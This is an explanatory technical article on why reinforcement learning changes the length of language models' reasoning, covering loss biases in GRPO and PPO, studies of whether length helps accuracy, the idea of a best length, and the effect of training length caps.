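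The text-only results are harder to reconcile with this view. On Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that gives short answers, replacing GSPO with LUSPO raised average response length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 41.3%. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same change raised length from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2025 from 59.2% to 76.3%. If extra length were only an artefact of a faulty loss, correcting the loss should not have increased both length and accuracy.

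Liu, Yin and colleagues conclude that longer responses let the model explore more. That is plausible, but multiplying by length also gives more weight to problems that draw long answers, which are mostly the harder ones, so the model may have improved because it learned more from hard problems. Testing both models at the same token budget would help distinguish these explanations.

### A theorem about PPO

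Fatemi and colleagues argue more generally that reinforcement learning lengthens responses whenever a model mostly fails. Their first theorem concerns PPO, which trains a second model to predict the response's reward after each token. A token's advantage depends on how these predictions change after it, with later changes discounted by a factor λ, usually 0.95.

Let *R* be the difference between the reward at the end and the last prediction. The final token then receives all of *R*, a token 20 places earlier receives 36% of it, and a token 100 places earlier receives less than 1%. Added up over a long response, these shares come to *R*/(1 − λ), or 20*R*. Dividing by the number of tokens *T* gives the average loss:

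$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For a wrong answer with *R* = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. For a right answer, the loss is negative, so a shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues infer that PPO favours long responses when the model is wrong and short ones when it is right.

The formula is correct, but this inference from it is wrong. An optimiser computes which change to the model's weights would reduce the loss on a fixed batch of responses, rather than choosing the response with the smallest loss. For a wrong answer, that change makes the penalised tokens less likely, whether the loss is 0.01 or 0.001. A smaller loss weakens this effect but does not reverse it. A response with zero advantage has zero loss and no influence on the update.

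A weaker push can still favour long failures, as in the example of the two wrong answers, but that effect came from the weight on the first token, where the two answers diverged. In PPO, hardly any of the final reward reaches a token that far back. Most of it falls on the last few dozen tokens, including the one that ends the response. So PPO may well lengthen wrong answers, but the more likely reason is that failure reduces the model's probability of stopping.

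The theorem also has an error term, which grows with ε, the largest change in the predicted reward from one token to the next. For a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens with *R* = −0.5, the main term is guaranteed to outweigh the error only if ε is below 0.00005. With a larger ε, the main term could still outweigh the error in practice, because rises and falls in the predictions may partly cancel.

### The token that ends the response

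Fatemi and colleagues' argument for GRPO relies on the same mechanism that Setlur and colleagues use in *e3*. Training on a wrong answer makes the model less likely to write the token that ends a response, and training on a right answer makes it more likely to. This argument is about the direction of the update, so it does not have the gap in the PPO argument.

On its own, though, it does not predict that responses will grow. The advantages in a GRPO group always sum to zero. If one answer in eight is right, it has an advantage of +2.65, and the seven wrong ones have −0.38 each, for a total of −2.65. Before any division by length, the total push to stop after right answers therefore equals the total push to continue after wrong ones. A hard problem does not favor longer responses merely because most answers to it are wrong. Whether responses grow depends on which answers are longer, how the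 loss weights them, and what the model carries over from one problem to another.

Fatemi and colleagues also object to Liu and colleagues' account of the length bias. They argue that a longer response increases both the number of terms in the sum and the divisor, so the average need not shrink. That is true of the value of the loss, but the bias concerns the weight on each token, which does shrink. In their third theorem, Fatemi and colleagues compare the first tokens of a short and a long correct answer and find that, under similar conditions, training reinforces the short one more strongly, which is half of what Liu and colleagues claimed.

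One experiment in the paper used four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1 could not solve even with extensive sampling, so every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. Under PPO, responses grew longer during training and the loss fell. Under GRPO, training on four such problems shrank responses to fewer than 80 tokens. When all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero, so the loss contained only a penalty for drifting from the original model. Very short responses probably incurred less of that penalty.

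These runs show that length can change greatly when the model has no successes to learn from, and that the direction depends on the algorithm. They do not establish Fatemi and colleagues' claim that loss minimisation is the main cause of growth in ordinary training. The fall in the loss is weak evidence for that claim, because the formula divides by length, so the loss of a wrong answer will fall whenever responses grow, whatever the cause. Since no attempt could succeed, the experiment also cannot show whether extra text would have helped on problems the model can solve.

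### A second phase on eight problems

If failure lengthens responses, training on problems that the model sometimes solves should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues tested this on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 16%, 25% and 37.5% of the time. In every set, with both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose as responses got shorter. They then proposed training in two phases, first on hard problems to build ability and then on solvable problems to remove excess length.

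They treated two models distilled from R1 as having already completed the first phase. For the second, they trained both with PPO on only eight problems from MATH, for fewer than 60 steps.

| | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
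| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved, but all six mathematics scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The averages over the four tests rose slightly, but only because scores improved on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Part of that improvement may come from boxing answers more often, since the reward was −1 for a response without a boxed answer and −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer.

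The shortened model was also less sensitive to how it was sampled. When the 1.5B models always chose the most probable next token, the original's score on MATH-500 dropped from 84% to 70%, while the shortened model stayed at 81%. The second phase removed about half the text while only slightly reducing performance in mathematics. This suggests that much of the text was unnecessary at inference, although both models had already learned to reason from R1's long traces.

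In a further experiment, reinforcement learning on four MATH problems raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that gives short answers, from 33.5% to 63.1%, and that of the 7B version from 47.5% to 67.1%. But Liu and colleagues found that these models are unusually sensitive to the template, the standard text that surrounds a question in the prompt. Without any training, the 1.5B model scored 33.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen's own template and 61.8% with no template. The 7B model scored 50.6% and 69.0%. Most of the gain from the four problems could therefore be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Reasoning length would then have little to do with it, so gains of this kind are poor evidence for or against the importance of length.

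### The choice of training problems

Removing easy problems from the training data can also make answers longer. Engineers commonly remove problems that a model always solves, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is right. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that this leaves mostly problems that need long answers, so the model comes to associate reward with length even on problems where a short answer would do.

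They also argue from information theory that a model could make itself more certain by writing more, even if the text is empty, because on average knowing more text never increases uncertainty about the final answer. This does not explain longer reasoning, because text that carries no information about the answer leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and the checker rewards correct answers rather than confident ones.

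The practical proposal is to keep moderately easy problems in the training set and give them extra weight. Bounhar and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already a reasoning model. The first stage of training used the easier mix, and a shorter second stage used harder problems. They limited responses to 16,000 tokens in training and 42,000 in testing.

| | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
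|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025, tokens | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| MATH-500, tokens | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard, accuracy | 4.6% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| Omni-MATH-Hard, tokens | 29,642 | 12,380 | 11,612 |

The final model used less than half as many tokens on AIME and got one fewer of the 30 problems right. Its average over six tests rose from 61.7% to 68.6%, but the whole increase came from Omni-MATH-Hard, a set of olympiad problems. The average of the other five fell slightly. The starting score of 4.6% on Omni-MATH-Hard is suspiciously low. A much larger Qwen model scored 8.1% on the same problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer scored 35.3%. The Qwen models were probably failing to finish their answers. If so, most of the gain came from finishing more answers.

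The same problem affects the training curve. During the first stage, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 33% to 70% with a limit of 16,000 tokens. But before this training, the model already scored 73.3% when allowed 42,000 tokens. So the curve mostly shows the model learning to fit its existing ability within the 16,000-token limit.

It's also unclear whether the easy problems caused this. More than 15% of responses hit the length cap at the start and normally received no reward, which would strongly favor shorter responses on any training set. Bounhar and colleagues report no run that kept the same cap but left out the easy problems. The GSPO comparison is cleaner. Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics while keeping the algorithm the same, and response length rose instead of falling.

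### Runs in which responses did not grow

If growth in length is a by-product, accuracy should rise in some runs while length stays flat or falls. This happened in the GSPO run on the original mix. It also happened when Plesner and colleagues trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to write short Python programs, with a fixed cap of 4,096 tokens. The median response got shorter throughout training. On new problems, the average reward, which is mostly the share of tests that a program passes, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 for one model and from 0.61 to 0.88 for the other.

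Accuracy clearly rose here without responses getting longer, but not necessarily because the models became better programmers. Early in training, some responses kept reconsidering ("But wait", "Alternatively") and used up the token budget before giving any code. A response without a code block received a reward of −0.25. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot distinguish better programs from better-presented ones in their records. Fatemi and colleagues cite a similar case, DeepScaleR, an open project in which responses got shorter early in training without harming accuracy.

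All of these examples except the GSPO run started from models that already wrote long reasoning and so had surplus text to cut. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, started from a short-answer base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 MATH problems with a cap of 3,072 tokens. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 71.6% to 79.8%, and its average over three years of AIME rose from 7.7% to 14.3%.

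This time, better formatting explains little of the gain. Wrong answers due to faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of the total, while correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. The training also avoided both biases described above. It gave every token in a batch equal weight instead of dividing by response length, and it used PPO with λ set to 1, which avoided concentrating the penalty on the last few tokens.

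The cap rules out growth on the scale of R1-Zero's, but responses could still have lengthened within 3,072 tokens. The run shows that a model that starts with short answers can improve its reasoning without room for very long rollouts, at least on problems of this difficulty. It does not show whether the model could have improved without any growth in length. The gain also depended surprisingly little on checking answers. Training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a model of human preferences without reference answers, raised the MATH-500 score to 79.2%. Perhaps the model already had much of the ability before this training, and many kinds of training would have brought it out.

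### Short right answers and long wrong ones

Right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, and Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that length does not help. The gap is large in thinking models. On AIME 2024, the 7B model distilled from R1 averaged 6,953 tokens when it was right and 14,576 when it was wrong. On MATH-500, the figures were 3,204 and 10,436. The gap is smaller in models that give short answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens on MATH-500 when it was right and 1,107 when it was wrong.

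Difficulty alone could produce this pattern, because models tend to write longer answers to hard problems and get more of them wrong. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on every easy problem and is right 90% of the time, and writes 10,000 on every hard problem and is right 10% of the time. If half the problems are hard, its right answers average 2,800 tokens and its wrong ones 9,200. Yet its right and wrong answers to any given problem are the same length. If it wrote only 2,000 tokens on the hard problems, it might never solve them.

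Cut-off responses widen the length gap between wrong and right answers, because they usually count as wrong and are also among the longest. Fatemi and colleagues mention dead ends, in which a model repeats itself or wanders off and is unlikely to recover. In such cases the failure causes the length, and stopping the model earlier would not have produced the right answer.

It would be fairer to compare several answers to the same problem and see whether the longer ones are right more or less often. GRPO also compares answers to the same problem, so even an unbiased loss will tend to lengthen responses if the longer answers in a group are more often right, and to shorten them if the shorter answers are. We cannot tell which is the case from the averages that Fatemi and colleagues report.

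### Behaviours that training makes more common

In longer traces, models check their work, express doubt and try alternatives more often. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already used "Aha" and "wait" in its responses before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

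In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o mark which of nine behaviours each trace contained. They compared thinking models with ordinary ones from the same families where possible. For each behaviour, they calculated the "lift", which is the accuracy of traces that contain it minus the accuracy of traces that do not.

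| Behaviour | Share of traces, ordinary models | Share of traces, thinking models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 3–15% | 21–55% | +12 to +20 points |
| Testing alternatives | 4–18% | 22–52% | +1 point |
| Admitting uncertainty | 4–28% | 25–85% | −14 to −16 points |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | about the same in both | about the same in both | +72 to +80 points |

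The three behaviours that were much more common in thinking models were the least closely linked to correct answers. Well-judged confidence was the most closely linked, but it was no more common in thinking models. This supports the suspicion that some of the added text only looks like careful reasoning.

The ranking may be biased because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it marked the traces. A judge that knows an answer is wrong will readily call a confident trace overconfident, so part of the large lift for confidence may come from the marking method. Difficulty is again a problem, since models express more doubt about hard questions.

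To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues generated eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared traces of the same problem. Traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without it in the thinking model, and 8 points more often in the ordinary model. In the thinking model, traces that tested alternatives were right 5 points more often, while admitting uncertainty made almost no difference. These results favour long reasoning more than the paper's title suggests, because self-correction takes up extra tokens and is associated with success even when difficulty is held constant, although this doesn't prove that it caused the success.

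This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' low count of successful corrections, which covered only complete candidate answers, not slips corrected mid-calculation. On MATH-500, thinking models reached the right answer in 41% of the traces that contained a detected fault, compared with 18% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, ordinary models recovered more often, 25% of the time compared with 11% for thinking models.

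### What the two sides actually disagree about

Both sides accept that updates from wrong answers can lengthen responses. Fatemi and colleagues also accept that a model may reach a right answer just because it kept writing, and that training then reinforces the whole response. Setlur and colleagues describe almost the same sequence of events, but they see it as how a model learns to search, while Fatemi and colleagues see it as a side effect of the loss that occasionally leads to a right answer.

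The dispute is therefore about how much of the added text is useful search. Some of it isn't, since Dr. GRPO removed part of the growth in length seen under GRPO without losing accuracy. But in *e3*, removing the updates from wrong answers also removed much of the benefit on tasks where the model could check its work, and LUSPO's correction to the loss function increased both length and accuracy. These results are compatible if the value of extra text varies. For example, a model that can recognise its mistakes might benefit from another 2,000 tokens on a hard problem but not on an easy one.

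## The view that each model and problem has a best length

If extra text helps on some problems and hurts on others, each problem may have a length that suits it best. On this view, accuracy rises with length up to a point that depends on the model and the problem, then levels off or falls. A short-answer base model would start below its best length, so reinforcement learning would have to lengthen its responses to improve it. A thinking base model might start above its best length, so training could shorten its responses without losing accuracy.

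The view can explain almost any change in length after the fact, as a move towards the best length. To test it, researchers have to find the best length independently, by having the model produce responses of many lengths and measuring accuracy at each.

### Training the same model to different lengths

Nohara and colleagues did this in their runs with a shared 16,000-token cap, starting from three small models. Two were thinking bases (the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and Qwen3-1.7B), and the third was Qwen3-4B-Base. For each, they compared several length-control methods at various strengths with a run that had no length control. One method reduces the reward for a right answer that is long compared with other right answers to the same problem. Another penalises length more on problems the model usually solves, and a third gives short right answers more weight in the update.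 Each trained model is one point on a graph of accuracy against average response length.

Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate response length, both in mathematics and in writing short programs. On AIME 2024, the version of Qwen3-4B-Base that averaged about 6,600 tokens scored 24.7%, while one that averaged over 12,000 scored 19.5%. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose unconstrained run matched or slightly beat its best length-controlled run.

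The peak also depends on the test. Qwen3-4B-Base had a best length on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 accuracy rose with length over the whole range for both Qwen models. The 5.2-point difference on AIME 2024 amounts to about one and a half of its 30 problems, which is enough to suggest a peak but not to locate it precisely.

Nohara and colleagues tested two other explanations on the distilled model. Models with heavy length penalties still lagged when every run had the same 576 hours of processor time, which gave them more training steps. This suggests that they don't do badly only because they see fewer tokens in training. Doubling the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens also did not change the pattern, so the test cutting off long responses does not seem to explain why they do badly.

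The latter check does not rule out endless loops as a cause of the drop in accuracy. Most responses that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000, so many of them may have been stuck in loops and would not have finished under any limit. If models trained to write more get stuck more often, their accuracy falls for a reason that has little to do with how much reasoning a problem needs.

### Better commonest answers, worse single answers

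Nohara and colleagues also asked why accuracy falls when responses are long. For each problem, they sampled many responses and took the most common answer, or mode. Mode accuracy, the share of problems on which this answer is right, kept improving with length even where the accuracy of single samples had levelled off or declined. Very short responses lowered both measures.

Longer reasoning therefore seems to improve the model's typical answer but make its individual answers vary more. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) had already argued that forcing a model to keep thinking leads to losses because its answers vary more. Nohara and colleagues add that the typical answer improves.

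A made-up test of two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Accuracy of single answers | Mode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | right 90% of the time, one wrong answer 10% | right 30%, one wrong answer 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Long responses | right 60%, four wrong answers 10% each | right 40%, six wrong answers 10% each | 50% | 100% |

With short responses, the model makes the same mistake on problem B most of the time. With longer responses, its wrong answers vary more, so the right answer becomes the most common one even though it still appears less than half the time. However, the model also makes more stray errors on problem A.

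The model with short responses is therefore the better choice for a single answer, but the other model may do better in a majority vote over several answers. The expected scores below assume that ties are broken at random.

| Answers in the vote | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 72% |
| very many | 50% | 100% |

So the best length for a vote can be longer than the best length for a single answer. A fair comparison should count total tokens, since nearly two responses of 6,600 tokens use as many tokens as one response of 12,000. In this example, the extra short responses would not help, because more votes make the wrong answer to problem B more certain to win. On a real test, whether they help depends on how many problems are like B.

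Unfinished responses could cause part of the same pattern. They give no answer, so they lower the accuracy of single samples, but they do not necessarily change which answer is most common among the finished responses. Voting would still help in that case, but because it ignores the unfinished ones.

### The February and June versions

The paper's first version, from February 2026, drew a more cautious conclusion. It tested only the distilled model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and only on mathematics. It warned that length penalties may hinder a model that is still learning to reason, while well-tuned length control can improve efficiency in a model that already reasons well. The June version replaced the base model with a larger one, added Qwen3-1.7B and programming, focused on the intermediate peak and mode accuracy, and dropped the warning from its abstract.

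The newer results do not settle whether the warning was right. Qwen3-4B-Base did better at a moderate length than at a long one on AIME 2024, which counts against the warning, but it lost accuracy on AIME 2025 as its responses got shorter, which is consistent with the warning.

Some of these methods may also work badly on base models because the lengths of their responses vary so much. Early in training, the lengths of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses to a single problem had a standard deviation of 110% of their mean, compared with 45% for the distilled model. With that much variation, losses that divide by response length weight the responses very unequally. Both standard GRPO and the method that favours short correct answers trained unstably on this base model, but not on the distilled one. So a failed length-control run on a base model may show only that the method was unstable.

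Nohara and colleagues could not get one popular method to work. The method draws 16 responses to each problem and trains on the shortest eight, but responses got longer on both of the February models. The researchers suspect that discarding the long responses also discards the long wrong ones, so the model never learns to avoid them.

### Why accumulating errors would produce a best length

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a simple theory of where the best length comes from. Splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a sum has *T* additions and the model works through it in *N* equal steps. Leaving out a constant factor, the chance of a right final answer is

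$$A(N) = \left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

Here *M* measures how much the model can do in one step, and *T*/(*NM*) is the chance that it gets a step's result wrong. That chance falls as the steps get smaller. The other error, σ, is the chance of writing down the wrong sub-problem in the first place. It is the same for large and small steps but grows with the size of the whole task, as σ = *T*/*C* for some constant *C*. When σ is small, the best number of steps is roughly

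$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{TC}{2}}$$

A stronger model has a larger *M* and so needs fewer steps, because it can do more in each one. A harder task has a larger *T* and needs more. With *C* set to 2,400, the full formula gives these values:

| Additions | Model's capability *M* | Best number of steps | Accuracy at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 48 | 4 | 56% |
| 24 | 96 | 2 | 75% |
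| 48 | 48 | 6 | 30% |

In the first case, accuracy is 50% with one step and 47% with 24, so the peak is fairly flat.

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on small GPT-2 models they trained to add strings of numbers. A special token at the start set how many additions the model did per step. On sums with 24 additions, one such model scored 96% with five steps, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. They then applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned an equal mix of lengths, and within 40 training steps it favoured the five-step solutions.

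The drop from 96% to 68% is steeper than the theory can explain. It corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.8% per step in the five-step solutions and 1.6% in the 24-step ones, whereas under the theory smaller steps should fail less often. The researchers had noticed that the models' training loss was about three times as high for writing down small sub-problems as for large ones, but they treated σ as constant for simplicity. Part of the drop therefore came from this particular way of writing the solutions.

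The theory also includes no way to correct an error. Wu, Wang and colleagues say that they do not model checking or backtracking explicitly and regard them as further ways of dividing up a task. This is the main difference from the simple model that Setlur and colleagues use, in which each further attempt can correct a failed response and none can make a correct one wrong. Real traces contain both calculation steps, which add risk of error, and checks, which reduce it when they succeed, so the best length depends on how well the model checks its work.

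They also simplify reinforcement learning by treating it as a choice among fixed lengths, each with a fixed accuracy, and show that the model ends up at the most accurate length. But training also changes how well the model reasons at every length, so the best length moves while the model is approaching it. In a training run on programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses got shorter as its accuracy rose. This fits the theory, but the run used GRPO, which divides each response's loss by its length and so also favours short correct answers.

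### How well the predictions hold for real models

Wu, Wang and colleagues prompted ordinary language models with worked examples of varying detail, collected 60 solutions per problem, and counted each line of text as a step. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, the best length fell from 14 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Problems that a model failed more often also tended to have longer best lengths, with a correlation of 0.57 for the smallest model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four larger Qwen and Llama models.

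These measurements are rough. In the comparison of model sizes, the researchers sorted solutions into bins by length. Each bin had about 30 questions, which differed from bin to bin, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from differences in difficulty. For a single hard problem, the best length may depend on one or two correct solutions out of 60, and a bin with only one solution gets a perfect score if that solution happens to be correct. Since long solutions are often rare, this alone could raise the measured best length for hard problems.

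*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports the same two trends, starting from a different theory. The length at which Qwen2.5-7B settled in training rose steadily from grade-school problems through the five levels of MATH, and larger models settled at shorter lengths. These results support the view, but the length at which training settles need not be the most accurate one, as the biases in GRPO's loss show.

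Wu, Wang and colleagues also tried using length to improve a majority vote. They grouped a model's answers by length, kept the three groups whose answers agreed most, and voted among those. This beat an ordinary vote on 100 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that models that write more have better majority-vote answers, because the method selects among one model's answers and does so by agreement, not directly by length.

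### Short and long answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to one question keeps difficulty constant. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten responses to each question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the one distilled from R1 and DeepScaleR, which its developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. They ranked the ten by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. The most accurate ranks were:

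| | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | fourth shortest | second shortest |
| DeepScaleR | second shortest | shortest |

The shortest response was correct on more than 60% of questions in every case. The best rank was lower for DeepScaleR on both tests. This is consistent with stronger models needing less text, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

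Su and colleagues limited responses to 8,000 tokens, which may make long answers look worse than they are. Wrong answers to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many of them. On GSM8K, the distilled model's wrong answers averaged only 842 tokens, so the limit can hardly have affected them. The peak was also furthest from the shortest response in this case, which makes it the study's best evidence that a response can be too short as well as too long.

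Cut-off responses do not explain the whole advantage of short answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) left out every response that had not finished thinking. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest response to each question still beat a random choice by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average, depending on the model.

A bad start can also make a response both long and wrong, as in the dead ends that Fatemi and colleagues mention. *Re²* (2026) found that longer responses to the same problem were less often right. It then tested the effect of a bad start by having models continue wrong responses that had been cut off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length. The more of the wrong response the models started from, the less often they recovered.

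Following a single trace is more informative. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) forced models to answer after each line of their reasoning. In five models that reason about images, stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, because the models sometimes reached a right answer and then abandoned it. But stopping there requires the answer key, and a model that must answer 20 times has 20 chances to guess right. Lucky guesses can't explain all of this, since the models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

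The effect of length also varies with problem difficulty. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found a clear peak in accuracy only on problems that the models solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Length made little difference on easier or harder problems. The method partly explains this, because accuracy has little room to vary on a problem that a model solves 5% of the time. The peak's position, near the average length of right answers, is also less informative than it looks, because He and colleagues measured every length relative to that average, so right answers were bound to cluster around it.

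### What an average over problems can hide

The best length for a whole test may not be the best length for any problem in it. Suppose half the problems are easy, and a model's accuracy on them is 90%, 80% and 50% at 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 tokens. On the other half, which are hard, its accuracy is 10%, 40% and 60% at the same lengths. The averages are 50%, 60% and 55%, so the best length for the test is 8,000 tokens. But accuracy is highest at 2,000 tokens on the easy problems and at 20,000 on the hard ones, so a model that adjusted its length to each problem would score 75%.

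The curves that Nohara and colleagues report are averages of this kind, and they come from models of at most 4 billion parameters. The single training cap of 16,000 tokens also makes the results for the longest outputs less certain. A model that averages more than 12,000 tokens on AIME problems probably hit that cap often on the hardest training problems. Its lower accuracy might then come from a poorer training signal, and a higher cap might move or remove the peak.

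Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, looked for separate peaks in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. They varied its response length by changing the prompt and found no single best length for the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. When they divided the problems into four groups by how much the model usually wrote, intermediate lengths did best in three of them. The group with the longest responses had no clear best length, although writing more could lower accuracy. They chose the group boundaries to give the clearest signal, so these peaks are suggestive at most.

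They also dispute that harder problems need longer reasoning. In their theory, each reasoning step is a choice among a few options, and the best number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Every AIME problem has the same thousand possible answers, so unless something else in the theory varies from problem to problem, it predicts one best length for all of AIME, which is not what Nadgir and colleagues found.

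## Does limiting response length during training lower the result?

The response length a model needs while learning may differ from the length that works best after training. Experiments that vary the length cap during training test this directly. But a capped model may do worse only because it lost training signal when its rollouts were cut off, and handling those rollouts better might fix this without a larger cap.

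### How a tight cap starves training

Suppose four rollouts on a hard problem need 9,000, 11,000, 13,000 and 15,000 tokens to finish, and all but the 11,000-token one would be correct. The table shows their GRPO advantages under three caps on response length.

| Tokens needed | Answer if it finishes | Cap of 16,000 | Cap of 12,000 | Cap of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | right | +0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
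| 11,000 | wrong | −1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 13,000 | right | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 15,000 | right | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |

With a cap of 12,000 tokens, the two longest solutions receive the same reward as the mistake, but the model still learns from the shortest one. With a cap of 8,000, every advantage is zero, so the model generates 32,000 tokens and learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this reward starvation in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*.

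How often it happens depends on the chance *p* that a single rollout reaches a right answer within the cap. A group of *G* independent rollouts carries information about correctness unless all of them succeed or all of them fail, so

$$P(\text{useful group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 16 rollouts, 97% of groups are useful when *p* is 20%, 56% when it is 5%, and only 15% when it is 1%. A tight cap therefore does the most harm on problems with long solutions. The model keeps learning from problems with short solutions, so its average reward can look good while it learns almost nothing from the rest. For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend tracking the share of groups in which the rewards differ, rather than the average reward or the share of rollouts that the cap cuts off.

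### A higher ceiling with a larger cap

Some of the best evidence that room matters comes from ScaleRL, a training recipe that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed in experiments costing more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted a curve to the results:

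$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the computing used so far, in GPU-hours, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited computing, *C*_mid is the point at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. Fitting such a curve lets researchers compare where two runs are heading as well as where they stand. The fitted values for three of the runs were:

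| Cap | Batch size | *C*_mid | *B* | Ceiling *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 32,000 tokens | 768 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 14,000 tokens | 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

Raising the cap from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the run's progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach. By the formula, after 5,000 GPU-hours the run with the lower cap had made 79% of its eventual gain, and the run with the higher cap only 18% of its own. After 50,000 GPU-hours, the lower-cap run would have made nearly 100% of its gain and the higher-cap run 94%. Anyone who stopped both runs early would have concluded that the larger cap was a mistake. Some of the delay arises because the curve measures progress in GPU-hours, and longer rollouts use more of them. The starting model had also learned to reason only from traces of up to 12,000 tokens, so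 it had no examples of longer reasoning to build on.

Khatri and colleagues ran the recipe three times with the lower cap to see how much the ceiling varied by chance. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, and the researchers adopted a margin of ±0.02. The gain of 0.035 is larger than that margin. Two errors of 0.02 in opposite directions could still account for the whole gain, but the run with the larger cap also overtook the other on AIME 2024.

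Running out of tokens probably doesn't explain the difference. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, ScaleRL interrupts the reasoning with a message that time is up, and the model then has 2,000 tokens to write its solution. A rollout that runs out of thinking time can therefore still earn a reward. Under the lower cap, fewer than 5% of responses went unfinished for over 90% of the training. In other recipes the researchers tried, training usually became unstable when the cap cut off 10% to 15% of responses, and accuracy fell and did not recover by itself. A bad result under a tight cap can therefore come from an unstable run, but both runs compared here were stable.

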